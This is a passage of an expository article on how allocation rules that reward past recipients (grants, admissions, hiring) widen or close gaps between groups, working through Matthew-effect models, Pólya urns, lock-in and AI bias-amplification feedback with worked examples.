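# Rich-get-richer feedback in repeated resource allocation: why rules that reward past recipients widen gaps between groups, and what stops them

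## Repeated allocation and how a small lead can grow

Repeated resource allocation means handing out something scarce in regular cycles, where the results of earlier cycles help decide who gets what in the next. Research councils do this with grants, banks with loans, schools with places in advanced classes and police forces with patrols. Many of them give more to those who received or succeeded before, often for the sensible reason that past results are readily available evidence about future ones. But the resource also helps produce the results. A laboratory publishes more with a grant than without one, so a council that rewards publications is partly rewarding its own earlier choice. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

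Whether repeated allocation widens, preserves or narrows a gap between two groups depends mostly on how steeply the next award rises with the last. A model with one adjustable number is enough to show this, but it requires a few definitions first.

### One funder and two groups

An imaginary research council awards 100 equal grants every year. Four hundred laboratories apply, 200 from older universities (group A) and 200 from newer ones (group B). A *group* is any set of applicants whose totals someone wants to compare. In each *round*, the council awards the grants, the laboratories do their work, and the council uses the results to update what it knows. A group's *share* is the fraction of the grants it receives in a round. The *allocation rule* is the procedure that turns the council's information into shares. In the first round, group A gets 55 grants and group B gets 45.

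Repeated allocation needs its own analysis because earlier rounds change the conditions of later ones. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) models a decision-maker who selects from groups A and B for T rounds and wants the largest total benefit over all of them. The selections in rounds 1 to t−1 affect the distribution of applicants in round t. A council with that goal might fund a laboratory with poor prospects this year because the grant would give it good prospects for the following nine.

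Two gaps can open between the groups. The *allocation gap* is the difference in what they receive, here ten grants. The *condition gap* is the difference in whatever the grants affect, such as equipment, trained staff and publications. The two can move in opposite directions. If group B starts with worse equipment, equal grants remove the allocation gap but leave the condition gap roughly where it was. Sending nearly everything to B for a few years would close the condition gap but create an allocation gap in B's favor.

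*Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which simulates lending to a blue group and a red group, measures wealth separately from loans because a wealth gap of zero shows that the groups have the same mean wealth but doesn't show who got the loans. In one simulated scenario, the groups received nearly equal numbers of loans, 243 and 227 per individual. In another, the blue group received 790 per individual and the red group 80.

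### Three meanings of a fair split

*Demographic parity* requires the council to select applicants from both groups at the same rate. With 200 applicants in each group and 100 grants, each group must receive 50, a success rate of 25 per cent. The actual split of 55 to 45 gives rates of 27.5 and 22.5 per cent, so it does not meet this requirement.

*Equal opportunity* applies the same idea only to applicants who are qualified. In symbols,

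$$\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{A, qualified}) = \Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{B, qualified}).$$

Suppose 120 laboratories in A and 80 in B could carry out what they propose, and the council funds only those. Equal opportunity then requires 60 grants for A and 40 for B, so that half of the qualified laboratories in each group succeed. This split violates demographic parity, since 30 per cent of all A's applicants succeed and only 20 per cent of B's. A split of 50 to 50 would satisfy demographic parity but violate equal opportunity, because 42 per cent of qualified laboratories in A would get a grant, compared with 62.5 per cent in B. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the most common definitions of fairness and advises choosing between them depending on the use.

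A *need-first rule* gives to whichever group is currently worst off, regardless of success rates. It is also called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, or max-min, because it raises the minimum. Suppose an index rates the groups' equipment at 60 for A and 50 for B, and the council has eight units of money to give each year, each of which raises one group's index by one point. In the first year, all eight units go to B, which rises to 58. In the second year, B gets two units to catch up with A, the council splits the other six evenly, and both groups finish at 63. The allocation gap is as large as possible in the first year, and the condition gap is gone by the end of the second.

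A *per-round constraint* requires a council to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity separately each year, without regard to later effects. Meeting it may reduce the number of useful results, and the *price of fairness* is the share lost. If the council could get 200 useful results a year by choosing freely and 190 under the constraint, the price of fairness is 5 per cent.

### A model to work by hand

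The simplest model of feedback uses odds. A split of 55 to 45 means odds of 55/45, or about 1.22, in favour of A. Next year's odds equal this year's odds raised to the power γ (gamma):

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_t$ is A's share in round t, and γ is the *feedback strength*. With γ = 2, squaring 1.22 gives odds of 1.49 to 1, which correspond to a share of 1.49/2.49, or 59.9 per cent. Squaring again gives odds of 2.23 and a share of 69.1 per cent. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

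| Round | A's share, γ = 2 | A's share, γ = 1 | A's share, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 55% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 55% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 55% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 55% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 55% | 50.2% |

After five rounds at γ = 2, group B has 0.2 per cent of the budget, so if the budget funds 100 grants, B gets none. The groups in this model differ only in their first split. A smaller initial lead only delays the outcome. If the split starts at 50.5 to 49.5, A needs three or four more rounds to reach the same share.

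A *fixed point* is a state that the process, on average, leaves unchanged from one round to the next. The even split is a fixed point for every γ, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Any small departure from it grows when γ is above 1, and any departure shrinks when γ is below 1. When γ = 1, every split is a fixed point, so an accidental lead in the first year lasts for good. The same threshold applies in random models in which awards are made one at a time. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* recounts that in these models one side ends up with nearly everything when the exponent is above 1, and both shares tend to a half when it is below 1.

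γ depends on both how steeply a research council rewards results and how strongly funding produces them, so the council's rule alone does not determine it. Suppose the council divides its budget in proportion to each group's results raised to the power a, and results are proportional to funding raised to the power b. Then γ = a × b. If a = 2, in a field where doubling the money raises output by about 40 per cent (b = 0.5), γ is 1 and the gap stays the same. In a field where doubling the money doubles the output (b = 1), the same rule gives γ = 2, and B loses almost all its funding within five years.

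Near an even split, γ is roughly the factor by which a lead over 50 per cent multiplies each round. A lead of five percentage points grows to about ten after one round at γ = 2 and shrinks to about two and a half at γ = 0.5. Practices that make selection steeper, such as funding only the top of a ranking or counting past grants as an achievement in themselves, raise γ, while caps on what one applicant can hold lower it.

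Strictly proportional allocation is neutral only if both groups are equally good at turning money into results, as assumed so far. In *Complex spatial organization in a simple model of resource allocation*, agents with different productivities share a fixed total, and each receives in the next step an amount proportional to what it has just produced. In the long run the most productive agent holds everything, although the resource spreads more widely when agents compete only locally. With two groups, each round multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by the ratio of their productivities. If A gets 5 per cent more out of each unit of money, a split of 55 to 45 in its favour becomes about 76 to 24 after 20 rounds. If B starts with the 55 instead, A overtakes it in the fifth round and its share keeps growing.

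Proportional allocation with unequal productivity also ends with one group holding everything, as at γ = 2, but for a different reason. The more productive group wins from any starting point, while at γ = 2 the early lead decides the winner. Someone who sees only that A's share keeps climbing can't tell which of these is happening, and much of the disagreement about rich-get-richer rules is over that question.

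*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies whether an allocation process that is meritocratic and fair in a single round stays fair once the awards confer lasting advantages. The model treats the two groups symmetrically, but random forces still periodically push them apart before the dynamics bring them back together. Groups that begin far apart, for example because of past discrimination, can take time to converge. This is roughly what one would expect from γ below 1 with noise added. Neither group stays ahead permanently, but there may well be a gap in any given year.

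### Where the name comes from, and two kinds of widening gap

The name "Matthew effect" dates from 1968, when the sociologist Robert Merton published *The Matthew Effect in Science*, which drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work, and for discoveries that several people make independently, while unknown scientists get too little. Merton took the name from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he repeated an admission that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that the original paper should have carried both their names, which makes her omission an example of the effect.

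Merton's 1968 paper is mostly about credit, but a short section deals with resources. He observed that centres of proven excellence receive far more research money than centres that have yet to make their mark, and that the rich get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". The 1988 sequel reports that in 1981 ten universities received about 28 per cent of the 4.4 billion dollars that the US government spent on academic research. Funding was highly concentrated that year, but one year's figure is not enough to tell whether the concentration was increasing, or why.

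The word "relatively" in Merton's sentence matters. The sociologist Daniel Rigney's chapter *What Is the Matthew Effect?* separates absolute Matthew effects, in which the rich gain and the poor lose, from relative ones, in which both gain and the rich gain by more. The example of a relative effect is a pair of bank accounts at 10 per cent interest, one opened with 1,000 dollars and the other with 100. After ten years they hold 2,594 and 259 dollars. The ratio is still ten to one, but the difference has grown from 900 dollars to 2,335. (Rigney also counts widening gaps in which everyone gets poorer and the poor do so faster.)

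A relative effect is impossible when the total is fixed, as with the council's 100 grants a year, because every gain comes out of someone else's holdings. If the council's budget grows by 10 per cent a year, it behaves like the bank. At γ = 1 the shares stay at 55 and 45, both groups get more each year, and the gap between them rises from 10 grants to about 26 over ten years. The gap therefore grows when measured in grants but not when measured in shares. At γ = 2, growth of 10 per cent a year is too little to keep group B at 45 grants. The whole budget would have to grow by 12 per cent in the first year, 30 per cent in the second and 85 per cent in the third.

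### Compounding across generations of AI models

Bohdal and colleagues apply the same comparison with compound interest to artificial intelligence. They are concerned about a loop between AI systems and the data that developers use to train the next ones. In their sentencing example, members of a group that the system is biased against serve longer sentences, which may make it harder for them to settle back into society. More of them may then reoffend, and the reoffending enters the data for the next version of the system. The bias therefore changes people's actual circumstances as well as the record of them. In their hiring example, the record alone is enough to pass on the bias, because a system trained on past hiring decisions learns whatever bias those decisions contained.

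They summarise the loop in what they call a toy model. The risk from unfairness at time t grows as

$$\text{risk} \sim \beta^{t},$$

where β (beta) is the rate at which each generation of models amplifies bias. If models merely reproduce the bias in their data, β = 1 and nothing grows. Bohdal and colleagues think β is typically above 1. An illustrative β of 1.05, an increase of 5 per cent per generation, gives 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65, so bias after 20 rounds is more than two and a half times what it was at the start. At 1.02 the factor would be 1.49, and at 1.10 it would be 6.7. Small errors in β matter a great deal over 20 rounds.

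With β = 1.05, the formula would widen the council's gap of 10 percentage points to more than 100 points by round 48, which is impossible. The share model avoids this by applying the same kind of growth to the logarithm of the odds. Each round raises the odds to the power γ, which multiplies their logarithm by γ, so after t rounds the logarithm has grown by a factor of γᵗ, just as the gap grows by βᵗ in Bohdal and colleagues' formula. With γ = 1.05, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 63 to 37 after 20 rounds, almost exactly what multiplying the gap by 2.65 would give. By round 48 the split is 89 to 11, and the larger share keeps rising towards 100. The toy model is therefore a decent approximation for a small gap over a short period. Merton had warned about the longer run, calling the extrapolation of local exponentials "notoriously misleading".

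The formula also gives no reason for β to stay constant, and the evidence is against it. Bohdal and colleagues support the claim that models amplify bias partly by citing *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues. The researchers trained image classifiers on samples of different sizes from one standard image collection. Beyond a certain size, more training data meant less amplification. Amplification was also lower when the training set was very small, and the researchers suggest this is probably because a model that learns spurious patterns doesn't learn the bias it would otherwise amplify. If β depends on the amount of data, and that amount changes from one generation to the next, a constant β is only a convenient assumption. Suppose instead that the first generation amplifies bias by 5 per cent and the excess halves with each later generation.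 The total increase then levels off at about 10 per cent, far below a factor of 2.65.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) repeats the claim of steady compounding. It argues that biased outputs shape human decisions, that the outcomes feed back into training data, and that each new model therefore embodies the distortions more deeply than the last. The supporting studies find that language models exaggerate biases relative to their training data. This is evidence for β above 1 in a single step, but it doesn't establish that the next generation exaggerates by the same factor again.

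*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) uses a more careful set-up to measure amplification. A first model learns from human-annotated examples. In each later round, developers add examples to the training set, some of them labelled by the latest model, and retrain on the enlarged set. Amplification is the difference between the bias in the current model's predictions and the bias in the original human annotations. This definition does not require the difference to grow at a fixed rate, or at all.

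### The views in dispute

People disagree about whether the rule is at fault. Some say the rule itself creates the gap, because even identical groups would drift apart under it. Others say that rewarding past success is efficient and that the gap stops growing on its own. People also disagree about what to do. Some think equal treatment in every round is enough. Others reply that equal treatment can leave the groups' long-run condition no better, or make it worse, so someone has to manage that condition directly. A third group wants allocation to follow need, credit or chance instead of past success.

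They disagree on three factual questions. The first is how strongly one award influences the next, which is the size of γ. Experiments that assign early successes at random can help answer it. The second is whether the record measures the group or the earlier allocation. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it lent to, so its records can't show how the people it turned away would have done. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. The third is whether a temporary correction lasts. In the share model, if a 55/45 split is pushed back to even for a single year, it stays even indefinitely at γ = 1. Below 1, the gap would have closed anyway, and above 1, the split stays even only until the first small disturbance.

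## The view that the rule itself creates the gap

The strongest case against history-based rules starts with two identical groups. If a rule creates a gap between them, that gap is not evidence that one group was better. In some models, proportional allocation and luck are enough to create a gap, while in others the gap closes unless the leading group gets extra help.

### Awards in proportion to past awards

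An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, traces this model to George Pólya, who used it to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things. For the research council, red balls are grants to group A and black balls are grants to group B. Each new grant goes to A with a probability equal to A's share of all grants so far. This is feedback strength γ = 1, but unlike in the share model, chance decides each award and the council looks at the whole record instead of last year's results.

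A and B are equally likely to win the first award. If A wins it, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so A's chance of winning the next award is 2/3. The chance that A wins both of the first two awards is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance of winning both, so the chance that they win one each is also 1/3. *Generic Behaviour of Strongly Reinforced Polya Urns* (2016 paper) notes that A's share has a discrete uniform distribution at every step, so after ten awards A is equally likely to have won any number from zero to ten.

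However, A's expected share stays constant, so on average the rule favours no group. If A holds a share s of n balls, it wins the next award with probability s, so its expected share afterwards is (sn + s)/(n + 1) = s. Probabilists call such a process a martingale.

As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less. The first award moves A's share by 17 percentage points and the hundredth by less than one, so the share settles down. The surprising part is where it settles. Pemantle gives the result: the final share is random and follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The density of this distribution at a share x is proportional to

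$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}.$$

From a 1-1 start, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every final split is equally likely. Each group ends above 75 per cent in a quarter of all histories, so in half of them one of two identical groups ends up with more than three times as much as the other. Luck matters most at the beginning. Once A has won the first award, it has a 75 per cent chance of finishing ahead, because its final share then follows Beta(2, 1).

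Chance produces smaller gaps when the groups start with a longer record. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and one group ends above 75 per cent in fewer than 2 per cent of histories. If the council starts from 55 grants to A and 45 to B, A's final share will usually be between 45 and 65 per cent. Proportional allocation can therefore produce large gaps by chance in a new field or a small programme, but much smaller ones between groups that have each already won hundreds of grants.

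The size of each award also matters. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* recounts that if an urn starts with r red and s black balls and each draw adds k more of the drawn colour, red's share converges to a random limit with a Beta(r/k, s/k) distribution. An urn that starts with ten balls of each colour and gains ten at every draw therefore behaves exactly like the 1-1 urn. A council that spends its budget on a few large research centres is closer to that case than one that makes many small grants.

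Luck in the urn is also hard to detect afterwards. The probability of any particular sequence of awards depends only on how many each group won, not on their order. Pemantle explains that, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the draws therefore look exactly like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose A's share settles at 80 per cent. A statistician who sees only this one record could equally well conclude that A had always had an 80 per cent chance of winning each award because its laboratories were better. No test on that record can separate this explanation from early luck. That would take many separate histories, or an experiment that changes who gets the early awards.

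### When awards rise faster than the record

A steeper rule gives the next award to A with probability

$$\frac{A^{\gamma}}{A^{\gamma}+B^{\gamma}},$$

where A and B now stand for the numbers of past awards. With 55 and 45 grants on record and γ = 2, A's chance is 59.9 per cent, as in the share model. The gap grows more slowly here, because new grants only add to an existing record. If the council updates its record once a year, A will hold about 57 per cent of all grants after the next hundred.

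When γ is above 1, the outcome is more extreme than in the Pólya urn. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) explain in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* that, after some point, one group wins every award and the other gets none.

In the proof, each group collects awards on its own clock, and a group with k awards waits an average of 1/k^γ units of time for the next one. If the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, the order in which the awards arrive has the same probabilities as in the urn. With γ = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. Each group would therefore collect infinitely many awards in a finite time, and once one group has done so, the other receives no more. With γ = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so both groups keep receiving awards.

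One group can monopolise the awards very early. If each group starts with one award and γ = 2, the chance that A wins every later award is 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 and so on, which comes to 27 per cent. B has the same chance, so in more than half of all histories one group never receives another award.

When the groups start with longer records, the group with the early lead usually wins. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a formula for the chance that the leader eventually takes everything. With γ = 2, A's chance is about 76 per cent if it leads 52 to 48 and about 96 per cent if it leads 55 to 45.

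A better group may still be unable to overcome such a lead. Suppose B's laboratories are 10 per cent better, so the council multiplies B's weight in the draw by 1.1, but A leads by 55 to 45. At γ = 2, when both records are long, the group with the larger product of quality and share almost always ends up taking everything. That product is 0.55 for A and 1.1 × 0.45 = 0.495 for B, so A almost always wins despite being worse. B would have to be more than 22 per cent better to have the larger product.

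Below γ = 1, the return to an even split can take a very long time. At γ = 0.8, the total number of awards has to grow about 32-fold for a gap to halve. For any γ between 0.5 and 1, one group eventually takes a permanent lead, though its margin keeps shrinking.

A little spillover between the groups has a similar effect on the Pólya urn. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the split eventually approaches 50-50, which Pemantle remarks many people find counterintuitive. But with those numbers, the urn would have to grow by a factor of roughly 10^150 to halve a gap. If one new ball in ten has the other colour, the factor is 32, the same as at γ = 0.8.

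### Lock-in

The best-known use of these ideas is in economics. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path dependence* gives railway gauges as an example. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order, and each has a natural preference for one of two technologies. While adoption is roughly balanced, buyers follow their own preference, so the lead rises and falls at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the preference of buyers who would otherwise choose its rival, and everyone buys the leader from then on. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and a lead of five is enough, reaching that point takes 25 purchases on average.

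*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the model as a random walk between two barriers. With increasing returns, the barriers absorb the walk, so it ends when it reaches either one. With diminishing returns, they reflect it, because a technology becomes less attractive as it grows popular and buyers turn back to the other. In an early version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur wrote that under increasing returns, small events do not always average out and can determine the path of market shares.

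Arthur concluded that the winning technology in a locked-in market is not necessarily the efficient one, that nobody can predict it from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it. The better laboratories that lose everything at γ = 2 illustrate the first conclusion.

The feedback created by a research council's rule is harder to defend than the feedback in Arthur's markets. Nobody chose the feedback between railway gauges, and a country benefits when all its lines use the same gauge. A council chooses how steeply it rewards results, so if a steep rule pushes γ above 1, the council could have avoided the lock-in that follows.

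### Fair admissions with unequal results

A defender of history-based rules could object that an urn model leaves out people's merit, which is the point of those rules. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, by Pokharel, Sen, Das and Ziani, addresses this objection with a model of college admissions in which the selection is as fair as possible.

Two groups have N members each. Every person is either a high type, who is likely to succeed, or a low type. A college has places for a fraction α of the whole population, where α is less than one half. Pokharel and colleagues require the admission rule to be meritocratic, fair and efficient. A meritocratic rule admits no low type while a high type is still waiting. A fair rule admits high types at the same rate in both groups, and likewise low types. (The requirement for low types goes beyond equal opportunity, which concerns only the qualified.)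 An efficient rule fills every place.

Only one deterministic rule does all three. Let x_A and x_B be the fractions of high types in the two groups. If there are at least as many high types as places, merit reserves every place for high types, and equal rates then fix group A's number of places at

$$\frac{x_A}{x_A+x_B}\cdot 2N\alpha.$$

If there are fewer high types than places, the college admits every high type. To be efficient, it must fill the remaining places with low types, and to keep rates equal, it must divide those places in proportion to the number of low types in each group, so it has no choice left to make.

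For example, if each group has 1,000 members and α = 0.3, there are 600 places. If A has 400 high types and B has 300, six sevenths of each group's high types get in, so A receives about 343 places and B about 257. If A has 300 high types and B has 200, all 500 get in, and the college divides the remaining 100 places proportionally between A's 700 low types and B's 800. A then receives about 347 places and B about 253.

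Each admitted student becomes or stays a high type with probability p, regardless of their previous type or group. A high type who is not admitted stays one with a much smaller probability q, and a low type who is not admitted stays a low type. The next generation inherits these types, and the college admits again.

#### Without a bonus for the leader

In this symmetric version, Pokharel and colleagues prove that the only fixed point is parity, with a fraction αp of high types in each group. For α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this fraction is 0.27. If each group has 1,000 people, the 270 high types in each group all get in, leaving 60 places, 30 for each group. Each group then has 300 students, of whom 90 per cent, or 270, become high types.

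The gap closes because of the leftover places. Suppose A has 340 high types and B has 200. All of them get in, and B receives 33 of the 60 remaining places and A 27, because B has more low types. After college, A has about 330 high types and B about 210, so the gap has shrunk from 140 to 121. It shrinks by roughly 14 per cent each generation, so halving it takes nearly five generations, or more than a century at 25 years per generation.

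If the high types outnumber the places, no places are left over and this correction does not occur. The number of high types then changes by the same factor in both groups, so the ratio between them stays constant, as in the share model at γ = 1. This phase always ends, because the total number of high types keeps falling until it is below the number of places.

A more effective college, meaning a higher p, makes gaps last longer. When nearly everyone who goes to college succeeds, few of the leading group's students fall back and few places open up. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the time it takes to halve a gap from about 5 generations to about 48. In simulations that start with 90 per cent high types in one group and 10 per cent in the other, Pokharel and colleagues find that the average time to reach near-parity grows almost sevenfold as p rises from 0.7 to 0.96.

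Chance keeps reopening gaps, and they are larger when the groups are small. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the model's equations imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points when each group has 100 members, and less than half a point when each has 10,000.

When resources are scarce, gaps that arise by chance are larger relative to the amount available. Simulations tested this over 100 generations with places for only a tenth of the population. With groups of about ten people, nearly all the high types could at some point belong to one group. With groups of about 100, the largest gap was still around half the possible maximum. Pokharel and colleagues accept that luck alone has little effect in university admissions, where the numbers are large. They think it matters more for promotions, for fellowships with a handful of recipients, and in youth sport, where the older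 children in an age group get more coaching because they are bigger.

#### With a bonus for the leader

The second version differs only in that members of whichever group currently has more high types get a small extra chance, ε (epsilon), of becoming or staying high types without college. Pokharel and colleagues call this an affinity advantage and have networks in mind, such as employers who prefer to hire from their own group. The college still treats everyone alike.

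Any bonus above zero now produces a permanent gap. Above a threshold, it shuts the other group out completely. With q set to zero for simplicity, the threshold is

$$\tilde{\varepsilon}=\frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

For α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. At that point A has 60 per cent high types and B has none. If A's 600 high types take all 600 places, college fails for 10 per cent of them, so A loses 60 high types. The other 400 members of A stay at home, and the bonus turns 15 per cent of them, also 60, into high types. A therefore has exactly enough high types to fill the college again, and no place is ever left for B.

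Solving the model's equations for smaller bonuses, with A in the lead, gives the rest of this table.

| Bonus ε | High types in A | High types in B | A's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 7% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The threshold is lower when places are scarcer. A bonus of 0.025 is enough to exclude B if the college takes a tenth of the population, but the bonus has to be 0.4 if the college takes 40 per cent. The threshold is also lower when the college is more effective. At α = 0.3 and p = 0.99, a bonus of 0.015 is enough.

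Pokharel and colleagues also simulated a world in which ability varies continuously, to check that their results did not depend on using two types and fixed probabilities. Two groups of 500 people start with the same bell curve of abilities, and the college admits those with the highest scores. Students gain a random boost that averages one standard deviation, and children inherit their parents' ability with some noise. When one group gets more places, its members who missed out receive a random bonus in the next generation.

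The researchers ran this model for 500 generations, 100 times for each setting, and averaged the results from the last 30 generations. Without the bonus, the groups shared the places about equally. With an average bonus of 0.06 standard deviations, the leading group took about 60 per cent of the places, and with 0.24 or more it often took over 70 per cent. More places reduced the gap but did not remove it. The exclusion in the simple model therefore looks like an extreme case, but the lasting gap does not depend on having only two types.

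### Hiring from familiar groups

In the admissions model, the college knows everyone's type. Baek and Makhdoumi drop that assumption in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* and find that a lack of information alone can produce a gap. In their model, a firm judges applicants better when they come from groups it has recently hired from, because it has seen how those employees turned out and because they help assess people with similar backgrounds. This experience becomes less useful over time, so the firm has to keep hiring from a group to keep judging it well.

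Skill follows the same bell curve in every group, with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². Because it knows the signal is noisy, it pulls its estimate towards the average by dividing the signal by 1 + σ². It then hires everyone whose estimated skill exceeds a bar τ, which lies above the average. The more noise there is, the closer to average everyone seems and the fewer applicants clear the bar. The share of applicants hired is

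$$q=\Pr\left(Z>\tau\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\right),$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. In the next round, the noise variance is 1/(Pq)^b, where P is the size of the group and b sets how quickly experience reduces noise. If the firm hires fewer people from a group, it judges that group's next applicants less well and hires fewer still.

In an example with P = 20, τ = 1 and b = 1, the firm last hired 1.5 per cent of the applicants from one group and 1.0 per cent from another of the same size. The first group's rate rises to 1.9, 2.8, 4.7 and 7.5 per cent in the following rounds and levels off at 11.6. The second group's rate falls to 0.7 and then 0.2 per cent, and soon the firm hires nobody from that group. The starting rate that separates these two outcomes is about 1.2 per cent. A firm with perfect information would hire 15.9 per cent from both groups.

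Baek and Makhdoumi prove that this pattern is general. Hiring nobody is always a stable outcome. If the bar is not too high, there is exactly one other stable outcome, where the hiring rate is positive, and the starting noise determines which of the two a group reaches.

Small groups do worse even with equal skill, because they give the firm fewer employees to learn from. In the example, a group three quarters the size needs a starting hiring rate of about 2.2 per cent to keep the rate from falling to zero, and the rate then levels off at 9.7 per cent. For a group half the size, the rate falls to zero from any start. An unbiased firm can therefore end up hiring at unequal rates.

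In another version, the groups compete for a fixed number of jobs. If jobs are scarce enough, the group with the lower starting rate eventually gets none. If the rates start equal, the smaller group loses out. If jobs are plentiful and the starting rates differ only slightly, both groups keep getting jobs. Scarcity has the same effect as in the admissions model, although the mechanism is different.

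### How much the models assume

An obvious objection is that the feedback these models show is built into their assumptions. A model with an exponent above 1 will produce a monopoly, and one that gives the leading group a bonus will keep that group in front.

The objection is weakest against the Pólya urn. Its only assumption is that awards are made in proportion to each group's record, which many people would call neutral, and that is enough to produce lasting gaps between identical groups. But the gaps are large only when the urn starts from short records, and a small amount of spillover removes them in the very long run. Monopoly requires γ above 1, and an urn model cannot show whether γ is that high in a real council or school.

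This objection applies more strongly to the admissions model. In its symmetric version, the leader has no advantage and gaps close. The permanent gap comes entirely from the bonus, which is unusual because the leading group gets all of it whether it is ahead by one person or by a thousand. This is why even a tiny ε prevents parity. If the bonus grew in proportion to the lead, small gaps would still close at α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, as long as each percentage point of lead added less than about 0.2 points of bonus. The richer simulation doesn't answer the objection, because it also gives the whole bonus to whichever group is ahead. Pokharel and colleagues support the bonus with research on job networks and on American universities, which hire most of their faculty from a few elite institutions. This research is evidence that networks help the leading group, but it doesn't show that the smallest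 lead brings the full benefit.

Baek and Makhdoumi address the objection most directly, with a simulation that leaves out their rule for how noise changes. A firm receives 5,000 applicants per round, each described by ten features, and uses a standard statistical method to predict skill from those features. It learns only from the people it hired in the previous round. The hiring bar was set so that 30 per cent of applicants would pass if prediction were perfect. After 100 rounds, the firm in every run hired either nobody or between 20 and 25 per cent of applicants. Starting with more data made the second outcome more likely.

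So the two outcomes can arise without the assumed noise rule, but the assumed use of regularisation in the prediction method contributes to them. Regularisation shrinks estimates towards zero when data are scarce, so a firm with little data predicts that everyone is close to average and hires nobody. Baek and Makhdoumi call this a key driver of the result. Many real systems use regularisation, but a firm could avoid the trap by hiring a few applicants at random to keep learning.

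They also tested what happens if the noise can't rise above some maximum, perhaps because experience with one group teaches the firm something about others. If the maximum is below the dividing line, the bad outcome disappears and groups of the same size reach the same hiring rate. Whether the rule separates identical groups therefore depends on how little the firm can know about people it has never hired. In the example with P = 20, the bad outcome disappears if the variance of the noise stays below about four times the variance of skill.

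## The view that rewarding past success is efficient and the gap limits itself

Defenders of history-based rules can accept all the findings from urn models about identical groups. They argue that real applicants differ, so a council that ignores past results will fund worse work. They add that rewarding results gives people a reason to produce them. They also expect the gap to stop growing long before the weaker group has nothing, because each further grant to the leader adds less than the one before.

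### Records as evidence

Suppose group A's laboratories really are better. A produces 15√x useful results from x grants, and B produces 10√x. A produces 50 per cent more with the same money, and either group needs four times the money to double its output. If the council splits its 100 grants evenly, it gets 177 results. The most it can get is 180, by giving 69 grants to A and 31 to B. Demographic parity, which requires the even split, therefore has a price of fairness of about 2 per cent.

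The council can find the best split without knowing these formulas by dividing each year's grants in proportion to the previous year's results. From an even start, A produces 106 results and B 71, so A gets 60 per cent of the next round, then 65, then 67, and eventually 69.2. Both groups then produce 1.8 results per grant, so the shares stop changing. This split is also efficient, because with square-root returns the last grant in either group adds half the average, or about 0.9 results, and moving a grant across would gain nothing. The starting split doesn't affect the final one. If B begins with 55 grants, A overtakes it after one round and still ends at 69.2 per cent.

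In the share model, with A's odds written as $o_t$, the general rule is

$$o_{t+1} = 1.5^{a}\, o_t^{\,ab},$$

where a is how steeply the council rewards results and b is how steeply results rise with funding. Three combinations give very different histories:

| Round | Constant returns, proportional rule (a = 1, b = 1) | Falling returns, proportional rule (a = 1, b = 0.5) | Falling returns, squared results (a = 2, b = 0.5) |
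|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 64.8% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 67.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 68.7% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 69.2% | over 99.9% |

The first two columns differ only in the marginal return. When it is constant, A's share keeps climbing, and when it falls, the same growth levels off. (With constant returns, giving A everything is also the efficient outcome, so a defender of the rule would not object to it.)

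The last column is a problem for this view. Returns fall just as they do in the middle column, but the council squares the results before dividing the money, and A ends up with all of it. Total output is then 150, which is 17 per cent below the best. An even split would have lost much less output. So the efficiency argument supports rewarding results in proportion, but not a steeper rule.

### Other brakes on a lead

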